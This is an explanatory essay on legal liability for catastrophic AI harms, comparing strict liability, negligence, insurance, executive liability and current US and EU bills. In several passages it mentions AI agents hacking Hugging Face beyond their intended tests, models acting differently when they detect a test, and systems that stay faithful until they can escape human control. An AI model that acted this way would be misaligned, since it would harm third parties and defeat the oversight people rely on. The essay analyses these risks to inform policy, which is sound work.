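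In an invented example, a $20 billion safeguard would cut the chance of a $10 trillion harm from 1% to 0.1%, which is worth $90 billion to society. A company with $1 trillion in assets would reduce its own expected loss by only $9 billion, so it would decline the safeguard. It would still buy an equally effective one that cost less than $9 billion. Liability therefore gives even a judgment-proof company some reason to be careful, but the company would need more than $2.2 trillion in assets for the $20 billion safeguard to be worth buying.

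The trillion dollars is close to the value investors have put on the largest AI companies. But most of that value is expected future profit, which a catastrophe would probably wipe out, so victims would collect much less than the valuation suggests. Shareholders would still lose the full amount, and that prospect deters the company.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence may encourage more care than strict liability when a company could go bankrupt. Strict liability gives a company no reason to make a possible disaster smaller if the smaller disaster would still bankrupt it. For a company with less than $1 trillion, a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage costs no more than a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion. Under negligence, the company can escape liability by taking reasonable care, so extra precautions may save it from bankruptcy.

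He works out the costs in an example to show how far negligence liability helps. A developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion in harm, and three levels of safety are available. Without any of them, the chance of disaster is 2%.

| Safety level | Price | Remaining chance of disaster | Price plus expected harm to society | Price plus developer's expected loss under strict liability | Developer's cost if a court accepts this level as reasonable care |
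|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $10 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability the developer chooses basic safety, which costs it least. Under a negligence rule, if courts required advanced safety, the developer would pay $50 million for it, because basic safety would cost $60 million including expected losses. But if courts required comprehensive safety, which is best for society, the developer would choose basic safety and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan is therefore right that negligence can do better than strict liability, but in his own example it fails to secure the best precaution. It also fails to secure the $20 billion safeguard, because the company could forgo it and face an expected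 loss of $10 billion.

Liability can even make a company more reckless once it has done serious harm. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment in two years has little more to lose, so it may take new risks, hoping to earn enough to survive. Ramakrishnan fears that an AI company in this position would speed up its work on more powerful systems.

A tax on risk would avoid the bankruptcy problem because the company would pay before any disaster. Shavell describes such taxes as a possible remedy when companies have too few assets. In the invented example, the government could charge $100 billion, which is 1% of $10 trillion. The safeguard would reduce the tax to $10 billion, so the company would buy the safeguard. But setting the tax would require knowing that the chance was 1% and that the safeguard would reduce it to 0.1%, and nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe so precisely.

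### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes collecting a similar charge through the courts. He argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. When a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have become such a disaster, he would make the company pay for the risk it took as well as the damage it did. LawAI's reason for acting at that point is that nobody could enforce the judgment after an uninsurable catastrophe.

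Suppose that a system has a 0.01% chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $10 billion. Suppose also that it has a 10% chance of causing a smaller warning incident that the company can pay for. If a court charges $100 billion whenever the warning incident occurs, the company expects to pay 10% of $100 billion, or $10 billion. It now has a reason to take the larger risk into account although nobody could ever sue over the catastrophe itself. (These numbers are invented too.)

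Weil assumes that precautions against the smaller incident would also help to prevent the catastrophe. If they don't, the company may choose precautions that leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged. For example, a filter that cut the chance of the warning incident from 10% to 5% would save the company $5 billion in expected charges, even if it made a catastrophe no less likely. The public might then be worse off, because it would get fewer warnings.

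Weil recognises this danger and would allow the extra damages only where the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm would also tend to reduce the larger risk. His formula would give heavy weight to how much the larger risk falls as the smaller one does, which economists call elasticity. If halving the chance of the smaller harm would also halve the chance of catastrophe, the extra damages would be high.

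A court would struggle to apply this to the attack on Hugging Face. It would have to estimate how likely the same agents were to cause a catastrophe, but OpenAI did not let outside investigators study what the agents would have done if a more harmful route had offered a high score. The charge would also depend heavily on the estimate. In the example above, an expert who put the chance at 0.1% instead of 0.01% would raise the charge from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

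The charge also grows as warnings become less likely. If the chance of a warning incident were 0.1%, the court would have to charge $10 trillion, and the company would be judgment-proof again. A capable system might give no warning at all. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a system that serves its users faithfully until it gets a chance to escape human control. Weil concedes that his proposal would deter AI companies only weakly if their decision-makers expected few warnings.

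American law would also have to change. Courts award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, not for ordinary carelessness, and Weil knows of no case in which a court based them on harm that never happened. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the warning incident had done $1 billion of damage, the charge in the example would be 100 times the compensation. Weil thinks legislators are more likely than judges to adopt his scheme, but a statute would still be subject to the constitutional limit.

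### From a reservoir to a language model

In the 1860s the mill owner John Rylands had contractors build a reservoir in Lancashire. The water burst through disused mine shafts under it and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not known about the shafts or been careless himself, but in 1868 the House of Lords made him pay. Under the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, someone who brings onto his land something likely to do harm if it escapes keeps it there at his own risk.

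American courts developed a related rule for *abnormally dangerous activities*, the dynamite rule that Porcaro wants to extend to AI. It covers uncommon activities with a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm that reasonable care can't remove. Weil would apply it to anyone who trains or deploys systems with properties that nobody can predict or control. Deven Desai of the Georgia Institute of Technology argues in *‘Strict liability’*, a November 2026 article, that strict liability would shift the risk of AI from the public to the companies.

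The physical harm requirement is an obstacle in many AI cases. Porcaro admits that courts have traditionally applied the rule to injuries and damaged property, not to stolen data or lost money. He thinks that judges might extend it, especially when a cyberattack also causes physical harm, and that state legislatures could adopt such a rule themselves. A hospital whose equipment failed after an attack would therefore have a better claim than Hugging Face.

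Ramakrishnan doubts that the rule will suit frontier AI for long. Strong hacking abilities may be unusual in 2026, but they will become common if rival companies and open-source developers catch up. A court would also have to decide which abilities were abnormally dangerous. An AI system that can attack a power grid unaided seems to qualify, but one that finds weaknesses in complex software may help defenders more than attackers. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it lets a court weigh those benefits against the danger.

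Weil replies that negligence law can't deal with the decision to build a dangerous system. Economists distinguish between how carefully someone does something and how much of it he does. A careful lorry driver is not negligent, however many unnecessary miles he drives, so negligence law gives him no financial reason to drive less. Under strict liability he pays for every accident he causes, so he has a reason to drive less. An AI developer might likewise take every known precaution and still do a greater amount of dangerous research than the public would want.

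Ramakrishnan answers that courts can find the decision itself negligent. English judges have said that nobody should play cricket on a ground where the game creates a substantial risk to people outside it, and a Pennsylvania court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug too harmful for anyone to use. These precedents would help a court hold a company responsible for releasing a particular model. They would help less with a company's decision to keep building more powerful systems, because each case concerned a single drug or cricket ground.

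Neither rule increases a company's assets, so the developer in the invented example would still decline the $20 billion safeguard even if courts called AI abnormally dangerous.

### Insurance and the nuclear pool

Few companies voluntarily insure themselves against liabilities larger than their assets. Shavell gives the example of someone with $10,000 who buys cover for $100,000. Her premium pays for $90,000 of losses that would otherwise fall on her victims. She has no selfish reason to buy that extra cover, so the law would have to require it.

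Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive to take care if the insurer can see what precautions a company has taken. Suppose an insurer covered the whole $10 trillion in the invented example and charged exactly what it expected to pay. The premium would be $100 billion without the safeguard and $10 billion with it. The company would save $90 billion by spending $20 billion on the safeguard, which is also the better choice for society. If the insurer couldn't tell whether the safeguard worked, it would charge the same either way, and the company would have no reason to buy the safeguard. Shavell allows that a government might do better to ban liability insurance when insurers can't observe how careful their customers are.

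There is some evidence that insurance can make companies safer. A 2019 paper by Judson Boomhower studied a rule that made Texas oil and gas producers insure against costs they might otherwise avoid by going bankrupt. He found that the rule substantially improved the environmental record of small producers, and that most of the production they gave up moved to larger companies with better records. A 2011 paper by Haitao Yin and colleagues estimated that replacing a state clean-up fund with private insurance, priced according to risk, had reduced leaks from petrol stations' underground tanks by more than 20%. Insurers can inspect a tank and learn from thousands of earlier leaks, but they have no record of AI catastrophes, and tests may not show them how a model will behave in use, because it may behave differently when it detects a test.

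Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. He thinks insurance could reduce harm in frontier AI, where founders may be overconfident and competition may distort spending on safety, but that this would require a law. The law would set up a specialised insurer, ideally owned by the AI companies it covered, to insure a few major developers against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. It would forbid a developer to meet the insurance requirement by insuring itself through a company it owns. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although it did not fund this research.

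The size of the harm is a more basic limit. The broker Aon estimated that the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had about $700 billion in capital at the end of 2024. That capital also has to cover hurricanes and earthquakes, but even all of it would cover about 7% of a $10 trillion loss.

The US nuclear industry has operated under a compromise since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to encourage companies to build reactors. Each large power plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors. The total available is about $16 billion, and the law limits the industry's liability to that amount. Congress has promised to consider what to do about any further losses. After a serious accident, operators give up some of their legal defences,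 which makes their liability close to strict.

The pool gives each operator a reason to care how safely the others run their reactors. In 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the industry founded an institute to inspect plants and share lessons. AI companies could set up a similar pool. If six developers each had to pay $50 billion after any one of them caused a catastrophe, they would have a strong reason to watch one another. But the pool of $300 billion would cover only 3% of the $10 trillion loss.

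Price-Anderson also limits what companies can lose, which in Shavell's model weakens their incentive to prevent the largest accidents. The US government also licenses and inspects reactors, so Congress has never relied on the threat of damages alone. Japanese law set no limit and made the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) liable for all the harm from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, whether or not it was at fault. In 2016 the Japanese government put the total cost at 21.5 trillion yen, then around $190 billion, or more than ten times the American pool. TEPCO survived only because the state took control of it and supplied much of the money.

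### Making executives pay, or sending them to prison

A company's bankruptcy doesn't protect its executives if the law holds them personally liable. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators might make directors and officers pay for a catastrophe if their company had failed to employ independent investigators or to use a safety measure that a comparable developer used. Executives would then have a reason to invite scrutiny before anything went wrong.

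No executive could pay for more than a tiny part of a catastrophe. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, nearly $100 billion. A higher court overturned the order in 2025 because it found that the executives had not had enough reason to expect such a large tsunami, although TEPCO's own staff had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible. The criminal courts also acquitted the executives who stood trial. An AI executive might raise the same defence if her staff had warned her about a danger that other experts considered speculative.

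The threat of prison doesn't depend on how much money someone has, so Shavell includes it among the possible remedies. Prosecutors can more easily prove a guilty state of mind when an executive has broken a specific rule. In 2010 an explosion at a West Virginia coal mine killed 29 people. A jury later convicted Don Blankenship, who had run the company, of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, but not of causing the deaths. He was sentenced to a year in prison. The prosecution depended on safety rules that existed before the explosion. Similar rules for AI companies would let prosecutors charge an executive who ignored them before anyone was hurt.

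### Cars, aircraft and reactors

Evidence that product liability makes products safer is weaker than one might expect. In 2010 Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky reviewed research on small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, and reported that the studies had found no evidence of this effect. They thought regulators and the fear of losing customers already gave manufacturers strong reasons to make these products safe. The legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky disputed their case against product liability. A small effect would be hard to detect, because safety was improving for other reasons.

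A 1994 US law prevents most people from suing the manufacturer of a small aircraft more than 18 years old. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2012 that the law was associated with a fall of about 13.6% in the probability of an accident. Owners retired old aircraft, flew less at night and took more precautions, apparently because they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. Less liability therefore seems to have led to fewer accidents, but pilots can do a great deal to protect themselves, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe could do nothing to prevent it.

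Drivers may respond to liability in a way that manufacturers do not. Several American states have limited the right to sue after a road accident and require drivers to claim from their own insurers instead. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia estimated in 2004 that these limits increased road deaths by about 6%. David Loughran's 2001 study for the research organisation RAND found no such effect. If Cohen and Dehejia are right, the threat of paying damages makes some people more careful, at least when accidents are common and someone can afford to pay for them.

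Lawsuits can also help regulators. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, who found that private lawyers had directly helped start car recalls by investigating defects. Early lawsuits against AI companies may help regulators in a similar way. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week before it released GPT-4o. OpenAI says that it tested the model thoroughly. Whatever the court decides, the case could reveal how the company made its decisions.

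The figures for safety rules are larger. A 2015 report for the US road safety regulator estimated that safety technologies, including seat belts and airbags, saved about 613,500 lives on American roads between 1960 and 2012. The regulator required most of these technologies at some point, but manufacturers had introduced some of them voluntarily, so the rules don't account for all the lives saved. In commercial aviation, a safety programme run by the US government and the industry reported that the risk of death fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The programme relied on companies sharing what they knew about dangers, and the government already had the power to ground aircraft.

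Aviation law also keeps that knowledge out of lawsuits. People who sue for damages after an American air crash can't use the federal safety board's accident report as evidence. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system can usually avoid a penalty. Legislators could offer AI companies similar protection for the findings of an official investigation while leaving victims free to sue on other evidence. Ramakrishnan worries that companies have an incentive to stay ignorant, and this protection would weaken that incentive.

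The record of American nuclear power is weaker evidence about which approach works, because operators have faced licences, inspections and shared liability at the same time. Three Mile Island led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs, which the insurers could easily pay. No American accident has exhausted the Price-Anderson pool.

These studies fit Shavell's distinction between ordinary accidents and major hazards. Liability is most likely to work when harms are frequent and traceable and the people who cause them can pay. Of the cases studied, the Texas oil producers are most like a judgment-proof AI company, and compulsory insurance worked better for them than the threat of a lawsuit alone. The study of petrol tanks supports the narrower point that insurance priced by risk prevents more leaks than a public fund that pays for the clean-up. None of the studies covers a company that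 could cause trillions of dollars of damage.

### Makers who do not believe the risk

Shavell's model assumes that the company knows the chance of disaster. If the true chance is 1% but the company's leaders believe it is 0.01%, they will undervalue the $20 billion safeguard even if they have unlimited money. They would expect it to reduce the chance from 0.01% to 0.001%, which makes it worth $0.9 billion to them. Competition makes this worse, because if five companies estimate the danger of the same experiment, the most optimistic one is the most likely to proceed.

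An insurer could help by making its own judgment of the risk. Weil would require developers to buy insurance before training or deploying advanced systems, with more cover for systems that have more dangerous abilities. Even a developer that thought the risk was tiny would have to persuade an insurer to sell it an affordable policy. The requirement would therefore work like a licence, with the insurer deciding whether the developer could proceed.

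Some developers believe AI could cause a catastrophe and build it anyway. Hubinger, for example, fears that AI might kill everyone, including him, and a lawsuit adds nothing to that threat. Developers with this fear may continue because they think someone else would build the system less carefully, or that the benefits justify the risk. A rule that binds every developer would address the first reason, but higher damages would not.

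After human extinction there would be no court, claimant or company to sue. Lawsuits might also fail after a disaster that people survived, for example if an AI system took control of the government or the damage stopped the courts from working. A company whose products had become essential might expect the government to rescue it, as TEPCO's history suggests. Ramakrishnan notes that the directors of a rescued company could still lose their positions and much of their wealth, so they would still have some reason to be careful.

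Despite these failures, liability can still be useful to a government that regulates AI. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little and companies may escape paying damages. For example, a regulator could require every developer to isolate its hacking agents from the internet, while the threat of a lawsuit could encourage each company to fix weaknesses the regulator didn't know about.

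Weil gives liability the larger role. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in February at which he would present it as the "central pillar" of AI governance. Ramakrishnan once held a similar view. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law, under which victims sue for damages, was the best way to regulate AI. He thought then that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he believed they were appearing and wanted independent inspectors with the legal power to check developers' work before anyone was harmed.

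## What current laws and bills demand, of whom, and when

European Union officials already have some of the powers that Ramakrishnan wants inspectors to have. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand an AI developer's documents, test its models and require it to withdraw a dangerous one from the market. The United States has no equivalent federal law. Because Congress has moved slowly, suing under existing laws is one of the main ways American victims can get redress in the near term, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

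Laws and bills on AI differ in who bears the duty, what triggers it, and whether it applies before or after anyone is hurt.

| Measure | Who must act or pay | Trigger | Before or after harm | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | A lawsuit over harm | After | In force since January 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including AI developers | A defect that harms a person | After | National laws due by 9 December 2026 |
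| AI Agent Accountability Act (US) | Developers and operators of agents | Hacking by an agent | Mostly after | Announced October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (US) | Developers | Harm to third parties | After | Draft, October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act (US) | Developers and some deployers | Harm from a defective system | After | Introduced 2025 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers | Putting a model on the EU market | Before | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
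| California SB 53 | Developers, mainly large ones | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Before | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | Much the same as SB 53 | Before | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act (US) | Large developers | Having trained a frontier model | Before | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | AI companies | Running a model | Before | Introduced July 2026 |
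| White House Accord (US) | Six companies | Their own promise | Before | Signed September 2026, voluntary |

Most of the US federal measures are only proposals. As of 9 November, the country still had no federal statute on liability for AI agents, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

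### Removing an excuse in California

AB 316 bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a California court that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant can still argue that the system did not cause the damage, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

A plaintiff also has to prove the other elements of the claim. The public interest law group that sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face relies partly on a California hacking law. According to Dickinson Wright, such laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct. AB 316 would stop OpenAI from blaming its agents, but it wouldn't establish that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing.

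Even without such a statute, blaming the machine has worked badly as a defence. In 2024 Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot on its website was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own wrong answers. The tribunal held the airline responsible for what the chatbot had said. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead, but did not decide whether the company was liable.

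### The EU's two directives on liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and an AI developer as its manufacturer. People harmed by a defective AI system can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data without having to prove that the developer was careless. Member states must put these rules into national law by 9 December 2026, and the rules cover products that go on the market after that date.

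The Directive also makes a defect easier to prove. Under Article 9, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, as long as the claimant shows that it is likely. Hilbert's proposed presumption for American courts would go further.

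Under the Directive, a manufacturer escapes liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, which is the case that worried Matthias. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, so a developer can't rely on its own ignorance of published research. The first victims of a new kind of failure might still recover nothing, though member states may remove the exception for some products.

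Two other limits matter for catastrophes. Only individuals can claim compensation, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to use other laws. A manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that it never put the product on the market or into service. A developer might use that defence if a prototype escaped during testing.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped claimants, including companies, who had to prove fault under national law. In some cases, courts could have presumed that a developer's breach of duty had caused what the AI system did. The Commission said in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. If an AI agent damages a European company's network, the company must therefore still prove fault under the law of whichever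 country hears the case.

### The gap in American hacking law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. A victim who has lost at least $5,000 can also sue. In the Hugging Face attack, no person at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in, and the law does not recognise the agents as capable of intent. Ohm told the September hearing that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws against AI companies, because legislators wrote the standard for human offenders.

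The victim can't use the Act to sue the developer for carelessness either, because its section on civil suits rules out claims for the "negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". She can still bring a negligence claim under state law, but she has to persuade a court that the developer owed a duty of care to a stranger whose network its agent attacked.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to close this gap. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the bill would create criminal and civil liability. It has one test for developers and another for *operators*, the people or companies that run an agent.

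According to MeriTalk's summary, the bill would make an operator liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop hacking offences, including attempts, so they could act before any damage was done.

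The test for operators is unclear because it depends on recklessness, which is a state of mind, and the law doesn't recognize states of mind in AI agents. A court might have to ask whether a person who did what the agent did would have been reckless, or look for recklessness in the operator instead.

The test for developers is stricter and easier to apply than the one Hawley outlined two days earlier, when he wrote of agents that companies design in a "reckless fashion". Failing to take reasonable safeguards against a danger the developer had reason to know about is close to ordinary negligence. The phrase "had reason to know" also makes developers less tempted to avoid testing.

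OpenAI would probably have met the first part of this test in July, since it was running the agents to measure how well they could hack. The outcome of a trial would have depended on whether its safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI's decision to restart its hacking tests despite what its staff had found on 5 July would have hurt its case.

Murphy says the bill would require the heads of big AI companies to develop AI responsibly "or face prison time". People are rarely imprisoned for failing to take reasonable care, and defence lawyers would object that an executive could go to jail for a misjudgment. The case for civil damages is stronger. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not apply if a model helped someone make a biological weapon.

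### Bills for other kinds of harm

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, published a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties most need such a law because they have no contract with the developer and may never have used its product. On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a separate framework for "catastrophic" risks from AI (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

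Senator Josh Hawley had already introduced the AI LEAD Act with Senator Dick Durbin in 2025. The bill would class AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. That would settle a question American courts have so far answered case by case. A claimant could usually win by showing that a reasonable alternative design existed. She could also win without showing this if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill doesn't expressly define that phrase.

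That second route could matter a great deal for frontier models. If there is no safe way to build a system, the victim cannot point to a reasonable alternative design, and under the usual American test she might lose for that reason. A court that found the whole design manifestly unreasonable would in effect be ruling that the company should not have built the system.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, contains the same phrase. Stone (2026) explains in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* that victims could sue developers for negligence or under strict liability, including for financial losses. A deployer who substantially modified or intentionally misused a system would count as its developer. If the developer and deployer both contributed to the harm, the victim could recover the full amount from either. Blackburn's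 draft therefore comes closer than the Hawley–Murphy bill to what Ohm and Porcaro want.

### Hawley's hearing and the White House Accord

At the hearing on 30 September, Hawley would not say whether AI threatens humanity's existence, saying he did not know. He complained that company leaders warn of this threat while disclaiming blame. He also accused them of seeking an exemption from antitrust law, permission to work with one another and a part in writing their own rules, all of which he rejected with "No, no, no", according to MeriTalk.

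The complaint is unfair to executives who accept liability, as Amodei does. Hawley's refusal to relax antitrust law also makes a joint slowdown harder, because competitors that agree to one may break that law. Without an exemption, they would need the government to impose the slowdown.

Hawley's party did not support him. Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China. The Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards, and Senator Andy Kim said voluntary commitments would not be enough. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recommended that evaluators work inside companies during development and that companies keep a record of their agents' reasoning, Roll Call reports. The senators did not agree on what to do next, according to Krishnan.

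The day before, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed the White House Accord. It sets out layers of controls and audits that companies should adopt, but no law penalises a company that ignores it. Blumenthal's complaint that companies could stop being "morally bound" is correct about the Accord itself.

Other laws may give the Accord a little force. Ohm told the hearing that the Federal Trade Commission could hold AI companies accountable under its ban on unfair and deceptive practices. If a company falsely told customers that it had the controls in the Accord, the commission could accuse it of deceiving them. A company could avoid that risk by openly withdrawing its promise.

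### What developers must do in Europe before harm occurs

The EU also has a voluntary code for AI developers, but it imposes binding duties too. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them for dangers, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Following the code is one way to show compliance, but developers that reject it must still meet these duties.

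These duties began to apply in August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion.

The AI Act is far from a licensing system, because developers don't need the Commission's permission to train or release a model, and the Commission usually has to find a problem before it can order a withdrawal. Most of the Act also doesn't apply to research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Developers must consider risks that arise during development, but only for models they sell or release, so this duty would do little about a prototype like the main one in the Hugging Face attack.

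### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies earlier in development, to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The plan must cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

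SB 53 lets a developer write its own safety plan and change it, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so it wouldn't prevent a developer from giving up a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company of Anthropic's size.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. A developer must tell the state about a loss of control if it causes death or injury, but the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. OpenAI might have had to report the attack under another category, which covers models that deceive their developers in ways that show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could argue that a particular incident didn't qualify.

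New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows SB 53 but shortens the usual deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. It allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Supporters of limits would have valued this prohibition most, but it was dropped in the changes Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated before signing the bill.

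Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits, so developers would no longer be the only judges of whether they followed their own plans. An auditor can catch a company that doesn't follow its plan, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act let the company decide much of what the plan contains.

### Federal drafts and the fate of state laws

A federal bill could override these state laws. In June 2026 Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. It would require audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. The sponsors argued for more uniform rules across the country, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains.

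The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States would keep their general laws and their power over what happens once a model is deployed. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that consumer groups and trade unions objected to the draft, while two technology trade associations supported it. A group of House members including Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said the draft could not serve "as the basis for productive dialogue".

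This draft would preserve ordinary negligence claims because negligence is part of general law, but it could override SB 53 and the RAISE Act because they regulate development. It would therefore leave lawsuits largely alone and replace state rules that apply before harm occurs with federal ones. Whether the public would be safer depends on how strong the final federal duties are, and states could not quickly make up for any weakness.

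President Trump has also tried to stop state regulation without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 threatened to withhold federal funds from states over their AI laws. An executive order can put pressure on states, but it can't by itself repeal their laws. Senators Chris Murphy and Brian Schatz introduced a bill to repeal the order, according to *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, from Murphy's office.

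Lieu has his own bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which he introduced with the Republican Nathaniel Moran in late July. It would require AI companies to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The secretary of homeland security could order a company to slow or shut down a system capable of "catastrophic harm", PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports. The bill would also make companies report certain incidents, so that officials learn about a danger in time to use that power.

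The government may already be able to do some of this. In his office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, Representative Ted Lieu said that the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities. Congress designed those controls to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, so they are an awkward basis for regulating what a company does with a model in its own laboratory.

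Hawley, the most prominent advocate of liability in Congress, also wants tests before harm occurs. His bill with Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control. In September the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Semafor judged that month that only a different bill, from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, had a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, a description that leaves out the accidental hacking that first alarmed Congress.

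### Certificates in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Some proposals would make companies harder to sue if they accept regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls liability a stick and immunity a carrot, which a government can offer in return for outside audits and disclosure. A company with immunity can disclose a fault without giving future plaintiffs evidence to use against it.

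An early version of California's SB 813 was a clear example of this bargain. The state would have approved private organisations to certify AI systems, and a developer with a certificate would have had a defence against claims for injury and property damage. In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a federal version, the RISE Act. It would have shielded developers who published technical details about their models from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI.

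Immunity is a lot to give a developer for passing a test that can miss faults. If a certified model had behaved well only during the test, people it later harmed might recover nothing. The developer would also have less reason to look for dangers the certifier missed. Legislators could offer weaker protection, for example by treating a certificate as evidence of reasonable care that a victim may try to rebut.

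SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules for general-purpose models give a developer no immunity for complying. California's AB 1405, as its sponsor proposed it in 2025, would require auditors to register and follow rules on their independence. That addresses a weakness in SB 813, because a certifier that competes for developers' business may be reluctant to fail them.

### Moving responsibility by contract

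Developers are using contracts to pass the cost of AI harms to their customers while legislators debate whether developers should pay. Under Meta's new commercial terms, which took effect on 30 October 2026, business customers are "solely responsible for and assume any and all risks associated with such AI ...", as quoted in National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*. A business accepts the terms by continuing to use Meta's products, and the only alternative Meta offers is to stop using them for business.

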